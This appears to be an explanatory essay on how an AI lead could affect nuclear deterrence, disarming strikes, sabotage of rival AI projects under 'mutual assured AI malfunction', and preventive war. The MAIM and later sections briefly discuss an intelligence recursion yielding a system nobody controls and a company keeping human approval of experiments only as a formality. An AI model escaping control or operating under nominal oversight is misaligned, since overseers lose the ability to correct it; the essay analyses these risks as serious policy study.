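|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Hit each one almost directly | Thick concrete and a fast launch | More accurate missiles |
| Mobile launchers | Find every truck and follow it until a weapon arrives | Movement, tunnels, netting, decoys | Faster searches of satellite images |
| Submarines at sea | Find them all and sink them within minutes | A vast and noisy ocean | Combining faint signals from many sensors |
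| Warning and command | Delay or block the order to retaliate | Duplicate networks, deep bunkers, standing orders | Finding flaws in software |
| Surviving missiles | Shoot down nearly all of them | Large numbers, decoys, other means of delivery | Cheaper interceptors, better tracking |

The sixth requirement is the political will to use nuclear weapons first. Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken leaders' reluctance to do so by allowing smaller warheads, so that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

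Disarming a nuclear-armed rival is easiest in peacetime. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that mobile launchers then sit in known garrisons and most submarines are in port, so the only hidden weapons are on the few submarines at sea. But a government rarely has a reason to risk nuclear war in peacetime, and once a crisis gives it one, the rival is likely to send its launchers and submarines out.

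### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker needs about a 99.5 percent chance against each submarine (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95), which means failing against one in two hundred instead of one in ten.

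A disarming strike that missed even one submarine could be catastrophic. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

In practice the attacks would not be independent. If the attacker relied on one tracking system for all ten submarines, the system might work against all of them 90 percent of the time and against none the other 10 percent. That raises the chance of complete success, but a failure would leave all ten submarines intact instead of one or two.

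The number of submarines matters just as much. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually has one on patrol, so an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying any given submarine would have the same chance of disarming Britain in peacetime. A lead far too small to disarm Russia might therefore threaten a smaller nuclear power.

Missile defence could make up for a few failures, but today's systems are small. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming independent shots and no decoys.

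### The case that AI could do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest versions of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could be decisive even against nuclear weapons. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, small drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors. He compared such a lead to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

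That comparison is weak because Iraq's army needed many units working together to stop an armoured attack, while a nuclear force can retaliate with only a few surviving weapons.

Pimpale's argument doesn't require superintelligence. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because the necessary satellites, undersea drones and interceptors cost too much. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to a tenth of today's level by doing most of the design, testing analysis and paperwork.

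He illustrates the effect with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A state that spends $100 million on 100 more missiles forces its rival to spend $1 billion on interceptors. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost the weaker side $1 million, stopping the same 100 missiles costs only $10 million. The weaker side would then run out of money before it could build enough missiles to be safe.

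Some of the trends behind this argument are older than today's AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that computers were making it harder for states to protect and hide their weapons. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. An attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 independent shots at a silo to match one warhead in 2017.

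Even so, one warhead for each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Two warheads per silo would leave two silos intact on average, with about a 13 percent chance of leaving none. Greater accuracy has made silos far more vulnerable, but a state that launches on warning could also empty them before the warheads arrive.

AI might also speed up the underlying science. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines goes on its first patrol. That submarine would face sensors its designers had not expected until long after its retirement.

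This is a scenario, not a forecast. According to the paper, researchers have very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

### Would interceptors become cheap enough?

Pimpale supports his cost forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales made up 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to making and launching products. If AI did all of the research, development, administration and sales work for free, total costs would therefore fall by a factor of only two or three.

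He replies that the price of the parts these companies buy also includes a lot of hidden design work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost a few thousand. If such savings were possible throughout the supply chain, prices might fall tenfold. But in his illustration the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, which the companies' accounts don't support.

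A tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors would still matter. Pimpale suggests that a leader might deploy about 100,000 of them in space, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each. Cutting the unit cost to $1 million would reduce the total to $100 billion, which a superpower could afford over several years.

Decoys could undo the advantage, though. Suppose each missile releases nine cheap decoys that the interceptors can't distinguish from the warhead, and the leader fires one interceptor at each object. Stopping a $1 million missile then takes ten interceptors. If each interceptor costs $1 million, the leader spends $10 million, the same unfavourable ratio as today. If the price falls to $100,000, the leader still spends $1 million and only breaks even.

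The leader's AI might learn to tell the real warhead from decoys. Winter-Levy expects AI to help with this, but points out that the AI would need reliable data on the rival's decoys. The rival can hide that data or deliberately mislead observers during missile tests.

### What the weaker side can do

James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, thinks that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he answers a series of imagined AGI threats with things a defender could do without AGI:

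- If AGI can break into the command system, the defender can disconnect the system from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.
- If AGI can predict a commander's plans, the commander can choose among them by tossing a coin.
- If AGI provides a perfect missile shield, the defender can deliver nuclear weapons by some other route.

Russia has already started on the last of these. Fearon notes that Russia's fears about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. He admits that he has no answer if AGI can control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks the country might then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

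Winter-Levy and Lalwani also stress cheap countermeasures. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. It can also keep its submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships protect them.

A nuclear-armed rival can prepare to retaliate even after losing its leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting every link to London would therefore not necessarily prevent retaliation.

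Pimpale accepts that defenders have options but thinks the leader could respond to each one faster. That seems right for expensive countermeasures such as new silos or submarines, but much less clear for netting and dummies. A state can change those in days, and they may cost less than the satellite time needed to see through them.

In the 2026 war in Iran, many mobile launchers survived weeks of bombing that AI had helped to plan, which is some evidence that they are hard to destroy even with AI. A nuclear attacker could hit a whole area instead of a single truck, but it would have only minutes to destroy the launchers.

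### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

The disagreement depends most on submarines. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another.

Pimpale cites research showing that, in some conditions, satellite radar can detect the wake a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. He concedes that satellites would provide only occasional sightings and that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could do this, because most have limited endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their presence. A network that covered the whole ocean would also need sensors in waters where the rival could remove them.

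Pruet and colleagues mention a possible breakthrough in superconductors, materials used in extremely sensitive magnetic detectors. Scientists have begun using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but nobody has confirmed a success.

Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Correspondence* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

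None of this proves that detection is impossible. If it became possible, countries might still be able to move their submarines to safer waters. Fearon reports his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships and submarines.

### How much time would the rival have?

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. Adaptation can be very slow. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They suggest that the United States prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

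The attacker would also face delays. Pimpale notes that once AI has automated the thinking, the pace of research depends on how fast people can run experiments. If experiments and construction take up two years of a ten-year programme and AI can't shorten them, the programme still takes at least two years. It could run ten times faster only if the work that AI can't speed up took no more than one of the original ten years.

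Pimpale estimates that a leader with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needs to disarm a rival. The best Chinese models have recently been about seven months behind American ones. With a lag like that, the rival would have similar models long before the leader finished building, and could use them to design countermeasures. To disarm the rival, the leader would need a much longer lead, or would have to turn models into weapons much faster than the rival did.

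Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, partly because governments may guard AI secrets more closely, though there is little public sign of a runaway lead so far.

The rival must also notice the danger. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit or a fleet of undersea drones would be hard to miss. But Winter-Levy warns that a state could use AI to get much more out of data it already collects, without building anything that others could see. A sudden improvement like this might leave the rival vulnerable before it knew that it had to adapt. Better data analysis would probably help more with finding weapons than with destroying them or shooting down any that survived.

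### Would a leader trust the plan?

An attacker could test parts of a disarming strike, for example by tracking a submarine for two months and checking the result when the submarine returned to port. But it could not rehearse the whole strike, and a trial attack on the rival's command network might look like the start of a real one. Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps must all work together the first time.

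Better AI might produce better simulations, but a leader would still have to trust them. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The AI error that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship gives some reason for doubt. The rival could also have a countermeasure that it had never used, so even a perfect record of tracking in peacetime would not show that the tracking would work in a war.

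Strategists disagree about how successful a disarming strike would have to be for a leader to order it. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who already expected a nuclear attack might accept odds that would look insane in peacetime.

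The capability might also matter without a strike. Pimpale suggests that a rival that knew it could no longer retaliate might give in to threats. Fearon thinks that leverage over a nuclear-armed state would remain limited, because nuclear powers compete by accepting more risk, and the state that cares more about the outcome can accept more risk than a stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

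Fearon's argument applies only while the weaker side can still retaliate, and Pimpale's applies once it can't or believes it can't. The difficult cases are in between, where the leader has perhaps an even chance of disarming its rival and neither side knows the odds.

### How the Soviet Union reacted to being behind

The Cold War provides the best evidence on how a nuclear power behaves when a rival threatens its deterrent. For a brief period in the 1950s, the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviets were still well behind in 1962, when they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for having few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. They then built hundreds of silos, and by about 1970 they had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States did.

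Soviet submarines were vulnerable for longer. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking them because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press write that during some periods the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that a new, more accurate type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions.

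The Soviets fitted submarines with longer-range missiles so that the submarines could stay in protected waters close to home, and later made them quieter. In the mid-1980s they deployed intercontinental missiles on trucks. They also built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much it left to a human crew.

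This record supports both sides of the argument about AI. The Soviet Union took about two decades to fix a serious weakness in its submarines, so a threatened state may adapt slowly. But the United States did not attack during that time. Tracking the submarines was never enough to disarm the Soviets, because they also had bombers and missiles in silos, and no president could be sure of destroying all these forces at once.

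China's experience suggests that a small and vulnerable arsenal can still deter. For decades, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States, but neither superpower tried to destroy its nuclear force once it had been built. This fits the view, which NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls optimistic, that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

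China now seems less willing to rely on that uncertainty. According to a Pentagon report described by the Arms Control Association, China has put missiles in about 100 of the silos in its new missile fields and has an estimated stock of just over 600 warheads. It began digging these silos before AI was a major factor in the nuclear balance, so American sensors, missile defences and accurate conventional weapons are more likely reasons for building them. An AI lead would improve all three.

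### Why belief alone can destabilise

An attacker needs much more confidence to launch a disarming strike than a defender needs to start preparing for one. In the example of ten submarines, almost any attacker would consider a 35 percent chance of complete success far too low, but a defender who believed its rival had that chance would be deeply alarmed. An AI lead could therefore change how the weaker side deploys its weapons long before the stronger side would dare to attack.

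Mistaken beliefs would have the same effect. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends less on when AGI arrives than on what leaders believe about it. The leading state would also struggle to correct a rival's mistaken belief, since it can't prove that it has no secret method of finding submarines.

The weaker side's first option is to build more weapons. This may restore its confidence, but the leading side can't tell whether the new weapons are for retaliation or a first strike, so it may build more too. More weapons in more places also create more opportunities for theft and accidents.

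Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper. It keeps silo-based missiles from being destroyed by launching them before an attack lands, but leaders may fire because of a faulty sensor. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and leaders with 15 minutes to think would mistake one alarm in a hundred for a real attack. The risk of accidental war is then 0.1 percent a year, or about 2 percent over 20 years. If faster weapons cut the time to five minutes, and leaders then mistake one alarm in twenty for a real attack, the 20-year risk rises to about 10 percent. These invented numbers illustrate how a policy that makes surprise attack less attractive can make accidental war much more likely.

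A state can also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital. That would make an AI-assisted cyberattack on the capital less useful, but Winter-Levy warns that it would raise the risk of accidents. In the 1950s, Wohlstetter gave the same warning about decentralised control.

Pimpale expects frightened states to threaten one another's satellites and AI industries as well. Satellites are a particularly dangerous target because the same satellites may help the leading state find mobile launchers and warn it of an attack. If the weaker state blinded them during a crisis to protect its launchers, the leading state might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

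## What can a rival that is falling behind in AI do?

A government that expects a rival's AI lead to keep growing has six broad options. The table lists them roughly in order of the risk of war.

| Option | What it needs | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Chips, researchers and time | The leader speeds up and the follower can't |
| Steal | A way into the leader's networks or staff, and chips to run the stolen model | The leader guards its models well, or wins by running far more copies |
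| Ally | Partners with chips or money to spare | The partners together still can't match the leader |
| Bargain | Something the leader wants or fears, and a way to check compliance | The leader no longer needs anything from the follower |
| Sabotage | Early warning and a way to reach the project | The leader has hidden, protected or finished the project |
| Attack | Weapons that can reach the data centres, and a willingness to face retaliation | The leader can block the attack |

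A state that loses a safer option may turn to a more dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, whose AI industry is weak. If Russia lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work, it might prefer outright war.

### Catching up, stealing and finding allies

Catching up is the safest option, and Chinese developers have roughly managed it so far by staying about seven months behind.

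A rival can catch up at once by stealing the leader's newest model, but it will fall behind again if its own progress is slower. Suppose it makes eight months of progress in the time the leader makes twelve. It will be four months behind a year after the theft, and seven months behind after 21 months. To catch up again it would have to steal another model, probably from a better-guarded company. Even with the same model, a rival with one sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run only 10,000 copies of an AI researcher while the leader ran 160,000.

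Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If those analysts are right, weak security has the benefit of discouraging attacks, because a government that expects to steal a rival's next model has less reason to bomb the building that houses it.

A rival could pool chips and money with its allies. By the estimate given earlier, each doubling of China's computing power would shorten its lag by a little over three months, so a partner with as much computing power as China would cut a seven-month lag roughly in half. China has no obvious partner of that kind, because the companies that make the most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all cooperate closely with the United States.

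### Bargaining from behind

RAND has studied the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would slow down if it expected the other to do the same.

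The difference depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Suppose each country gets 8 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down while the other races. If racing alone is worth 10, it beats slowing down in every case. But a lone racer might lose control of its own system, which could reduce the value of racing alone to 6. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* then does better to slow down itself if

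8*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above one half.

The threat of sabotage can also make slowing down together the better choice. For example, if racing alone is worth 10 when it works but only 1 when the rival wrecks the project, a 23 percent chance of sabotage is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja make a related argument that deterrence is a route to cooperation, because wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

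Timing is another obstacle to bargaining. The follower has the most to offer while the leader still fears that the follower will catch up or interfere, but governments may not yet agree that anything important is at stake. The collection of papers by Kreps and colleagues includes the view that arms control is ill suited to AGI, and a proposal for an "AI cartel" instead. But cartels last only while each member expects to gain more from restraint than from cheating.

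### How MAIM would work

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully. A state would most likely reach that position through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls, so even the leader's allies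 would have reason to fear it.

The last premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to build underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. They also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and say that powerful states could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against such disruption would take a long time and slow the project down.

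States would respond to a threatening project in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving on to open cyberattacks, and finally threatening physical attacks on data centres. Each step is supposed to show the rival that worse will follow if it continues.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mostly deterrence by denial, because states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat of punishment after an attack. MAIM is stable only if states can see one another's projects and leave their own vulnerable to attack. They should also build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and they expect MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

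### Can a state see the danger in time?

MAIM fails if a state can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will often get this wrong. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may not notice a better algorithm. DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1's release in January 2025 surprised them.

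Progress may also come in bursts, faster than intelligence agencies can interpret what they collect. A rival of the United States would have to watch at least a dozen American developers, some with several sites. A government can't easily tell a spy who is measuring its progress from one who is stealing its methods, so it will try to keep both out. It might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is.

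A state might see China buying chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new type of model and not respond until it is too late.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when spies are good. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival has begun a recursion. Its opponent's spies would notice a real one 90 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of the years without one, they would report one anyway. Over 1,000 years they would report 18 real recursions and 49 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 27 percent of the time. That is still higher than the 17 percent suspicion that was enough to justify an attack in the earlier example of a secret weapon. If inspections reduced the rate of false alarms to 0.5 percent, an alarm would be right about 79 percent of the time.

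The article also warns of a spiral in which each side, fearing an attack as soon as it looks close to success, could decide to attack first.

In a reply to the critic Jason Ross Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and need little justification to prepare cyberattacks against them, and that MAIM would at least add inspections and ways to check where chips are.

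The AI Frontiers article is right that abandoning MAIM would not make projects easier to observe. But a government that has adopted sabotage as a policy will have plans and trained people ready, so it may act on weaker evidence than one that has to improvise. The article also objects that some of the inspection tools do not exist yet and may arrive after the dangerous period has begun.

The follower may know more about the leader's AI projects than the leader knows about the follower's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, doubts that the United States can stop China from tracking technical developments inside American projects. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although they publish many of their models.

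### Where is the line?

Several critics complained that MAIM has no redline, a clear threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without people, is one. They think it would clearly justify disruption. They accept that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

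David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might last only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier redline if necessary. If a government needs two months to notice a recursion, confirm it and decide what to do, it would have ten months to act during a recursion that takes a year, but a six-week recursion would end before it had decided.

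Another difficulty with a slow recursion is that nobody may be able to say when it started. Rendall and colleagues think it is arguably already in an early stage, because AI agents play a crucial role in writing code for AI development. A company could give AI a little more of its research every month without any single month looking like the moment for a rival to attack. It could also keep its research just short of full autonomy by having a person approve each experiment as a formality.

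Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without a precisely defined threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. The absence of such an attack is fairly weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to try one. A national blackout is also a single, obvious event, whereas the automation of research happens gradually and out of sight.

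Another suggestion is that governments keep talking about how they would respond to particular developments. If talking fails, a government can use minor sabotage early on to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The rival might understand the warning, or it might think a larger attack has begun.

### What if sabotage fails or only delays the project?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Abecassis made a similar point about a state determined to win.

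Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, while quitting is worth 0. If sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, continuing is worth

100 × (1 − *s*) − 10

This is above zero unless *s* is more than 90 percent. Sabotage would have to be extremely reliable to deter anyone on these terms.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that won't give up. That state must spend money and effort protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It might also choose slower and less alarming methods. In the example, if protection costs 30, the project's total cost rises to 40, and a 60 percent chance of sabotage is enough to make quitting as good as continuing.

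However, protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it cuts the chance of success, *s*, from 95 to 50 percent, the protected project is worth 10 and the unprotected one −5. The racing state would then build the defences and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja expect its rivals to treat this as proof of hostile intentions that justifies stronger measures. If so, a failure at one step of the ladder pushes the states towards the next.

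A follower also gains little from delaying the leader by less than the gap between them. If the follower is seven months behind, and each sabotage attempt has an even chance of delaying the leader by four months, it needs three or four attempts on average to catch up. The leader will probably fix the weakness that the first attempt exploited, and it can sabotage the follower in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Sabotage probably delayed the programme, but it did not prevent the wars of 2025 and 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

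### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seems harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China were only months apart. Like Abecassis, they also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which one of the three RAND critics returned to the subject, also questions whether the threat is credible and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

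Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say security analysts in Washington already understand the argument and those in Beijing probably do too. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, and that those words better describe a bid for total dominance.

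This may help a government justify sabotage afterwards, but it doesn't make retaliation less likely. A state that bombed data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war over a project whose progress it could only estimate.

A threat of covert cyberattack is easier to believe, because the attacker runs less risk. But cyberweapons are hard to use as deterrents. A state can show a missile to its rival without making the missile useless, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the rival will fix it. If it reveals nothing, the rival may doubt that the state can do any damage.

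Wildeford and Delaney also argued that the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja said this doesn't matter, because MAIM stops projects directly and the risk of sabotage alone can deter. They have a point about stopping a project, but secret sabotage could fail completely as a warning. AI training also breaks down for ordinary reasons, so the victim might blame a faulty chip.

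The follower will probably become less able to carry out cyberattacks as the gap grows, because the leader can use its better models to find and repair flaws in its own networks. A follower that expects this has a reason to use its cyberweapons before they stop working.

Chip supplies may be a more lasting weakness. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. A halt in Taiwanese production would hurt almost everyone, but a country already cut off from the best chips by export controls would have less to lose than the leader. Controls that widen the gap may therefore also weaken the follower's interest in keeping the factories running.

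### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash used a framework of political variables to analyse three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to preventive war. They examined what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, without assessing whether it would. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI. This is even more so if they also expect that change will be rapid and that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage.

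If a leader had a 50 percent chance of holding each of these four beliefs, independently of the others, the chance of holding all four would be about 6 percent. But the beliefs tend to go together. Someone who thinks AI will soon automate research could easily accept all of them, so the real chance might be several times higher.

Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but saying little will leave them unprepared when AGI arrives.

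Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. The main reason to race is that the winner might be able to dominate everyone else, but that prospect would also give rivals a strong reason to attack the leader before it won.

Rendall and colleagues take a position between the two. They doubt that governments take superintelligence seriously, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they think states might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way in a rival state.

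These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Burdette and Demelash judge the overall risk, while Katzke and Futerman ask what follows once leaders have accepted the case for racing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a government comes to believe its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a 20 percent chance that it attacks if it does. The overall risk is 2 percent, which many people would call low. If AI progress raised the chance of that belief to 60 percent, the overall risk would be 12 percent, even if the government were no more likely to act on that belief.

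*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND crisis exercise in which someone playing the American national security adviser led participants through a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants' views on the advantage of being first shaped how seriously they considered destabilising actions. They weren't at risk of a real attack, so they may have been bolder than officials would be, but the pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's analysis.

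### What do American and Chinese leaders believe?

American leaders openly say they are in an AI race and are winning it. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. Trump has political reasons to sound confident, and the surprise over DeepSeek in 2025 suggests that American officials had overestimated their lead.

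Chinese intentions are harder to judge. According to the AI Frontiers article, the big American companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese companies tend to speak of the national aim of leading in AI by 2030. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A commentary on the website of CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that no major power wants to fall behind, but that some of the worst risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. The commentary is not an official statement, and Chinese intelligence agencies may hold quite different views.

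IAPS asks what China would fear about an American superintelligence. American leaders could use it to disempower China, or they could lose control of it and it might disempower both countries. Either fear could lead Beijing to sabotage an American project. But a government that mainly feared American control would want a superintelligence of its own, whereas one that mainly feared a loss of control would gain little by building one first and might settle for inspections that kept both sides from doing so.

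## What can the leader do to make its lead less dangerous?

A rival that fears the lead may attack, and the leader's own developers, trying to stay ahead, may skip safety work and cause an accident that harms everyone. Measures that reduce one of these dangers can make the other worse.

### Getting through the uncertain period quickly

In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She draws on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself but frightens others, who can't tell whether it plans to defend or attack. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through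 crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

A faster race would shorten this period, provided that each government could follow the other's progress. Kreps thinks they could do so from published test results and figures for computing power, without learning how the models work. Rival governments might then use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out. If their simulations roughly agreed, the governments would be less likely to misread each other.

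Racing through the dangerous period helps only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk of war. A 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 10 percent over ten years. If racing cuts the period to five years but doubles the annual risk, the total is still about 10 percent, not counting any accidents caused by haste.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks haste is the main problem. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. She assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer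 task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so trying to shorten it would achieve little.

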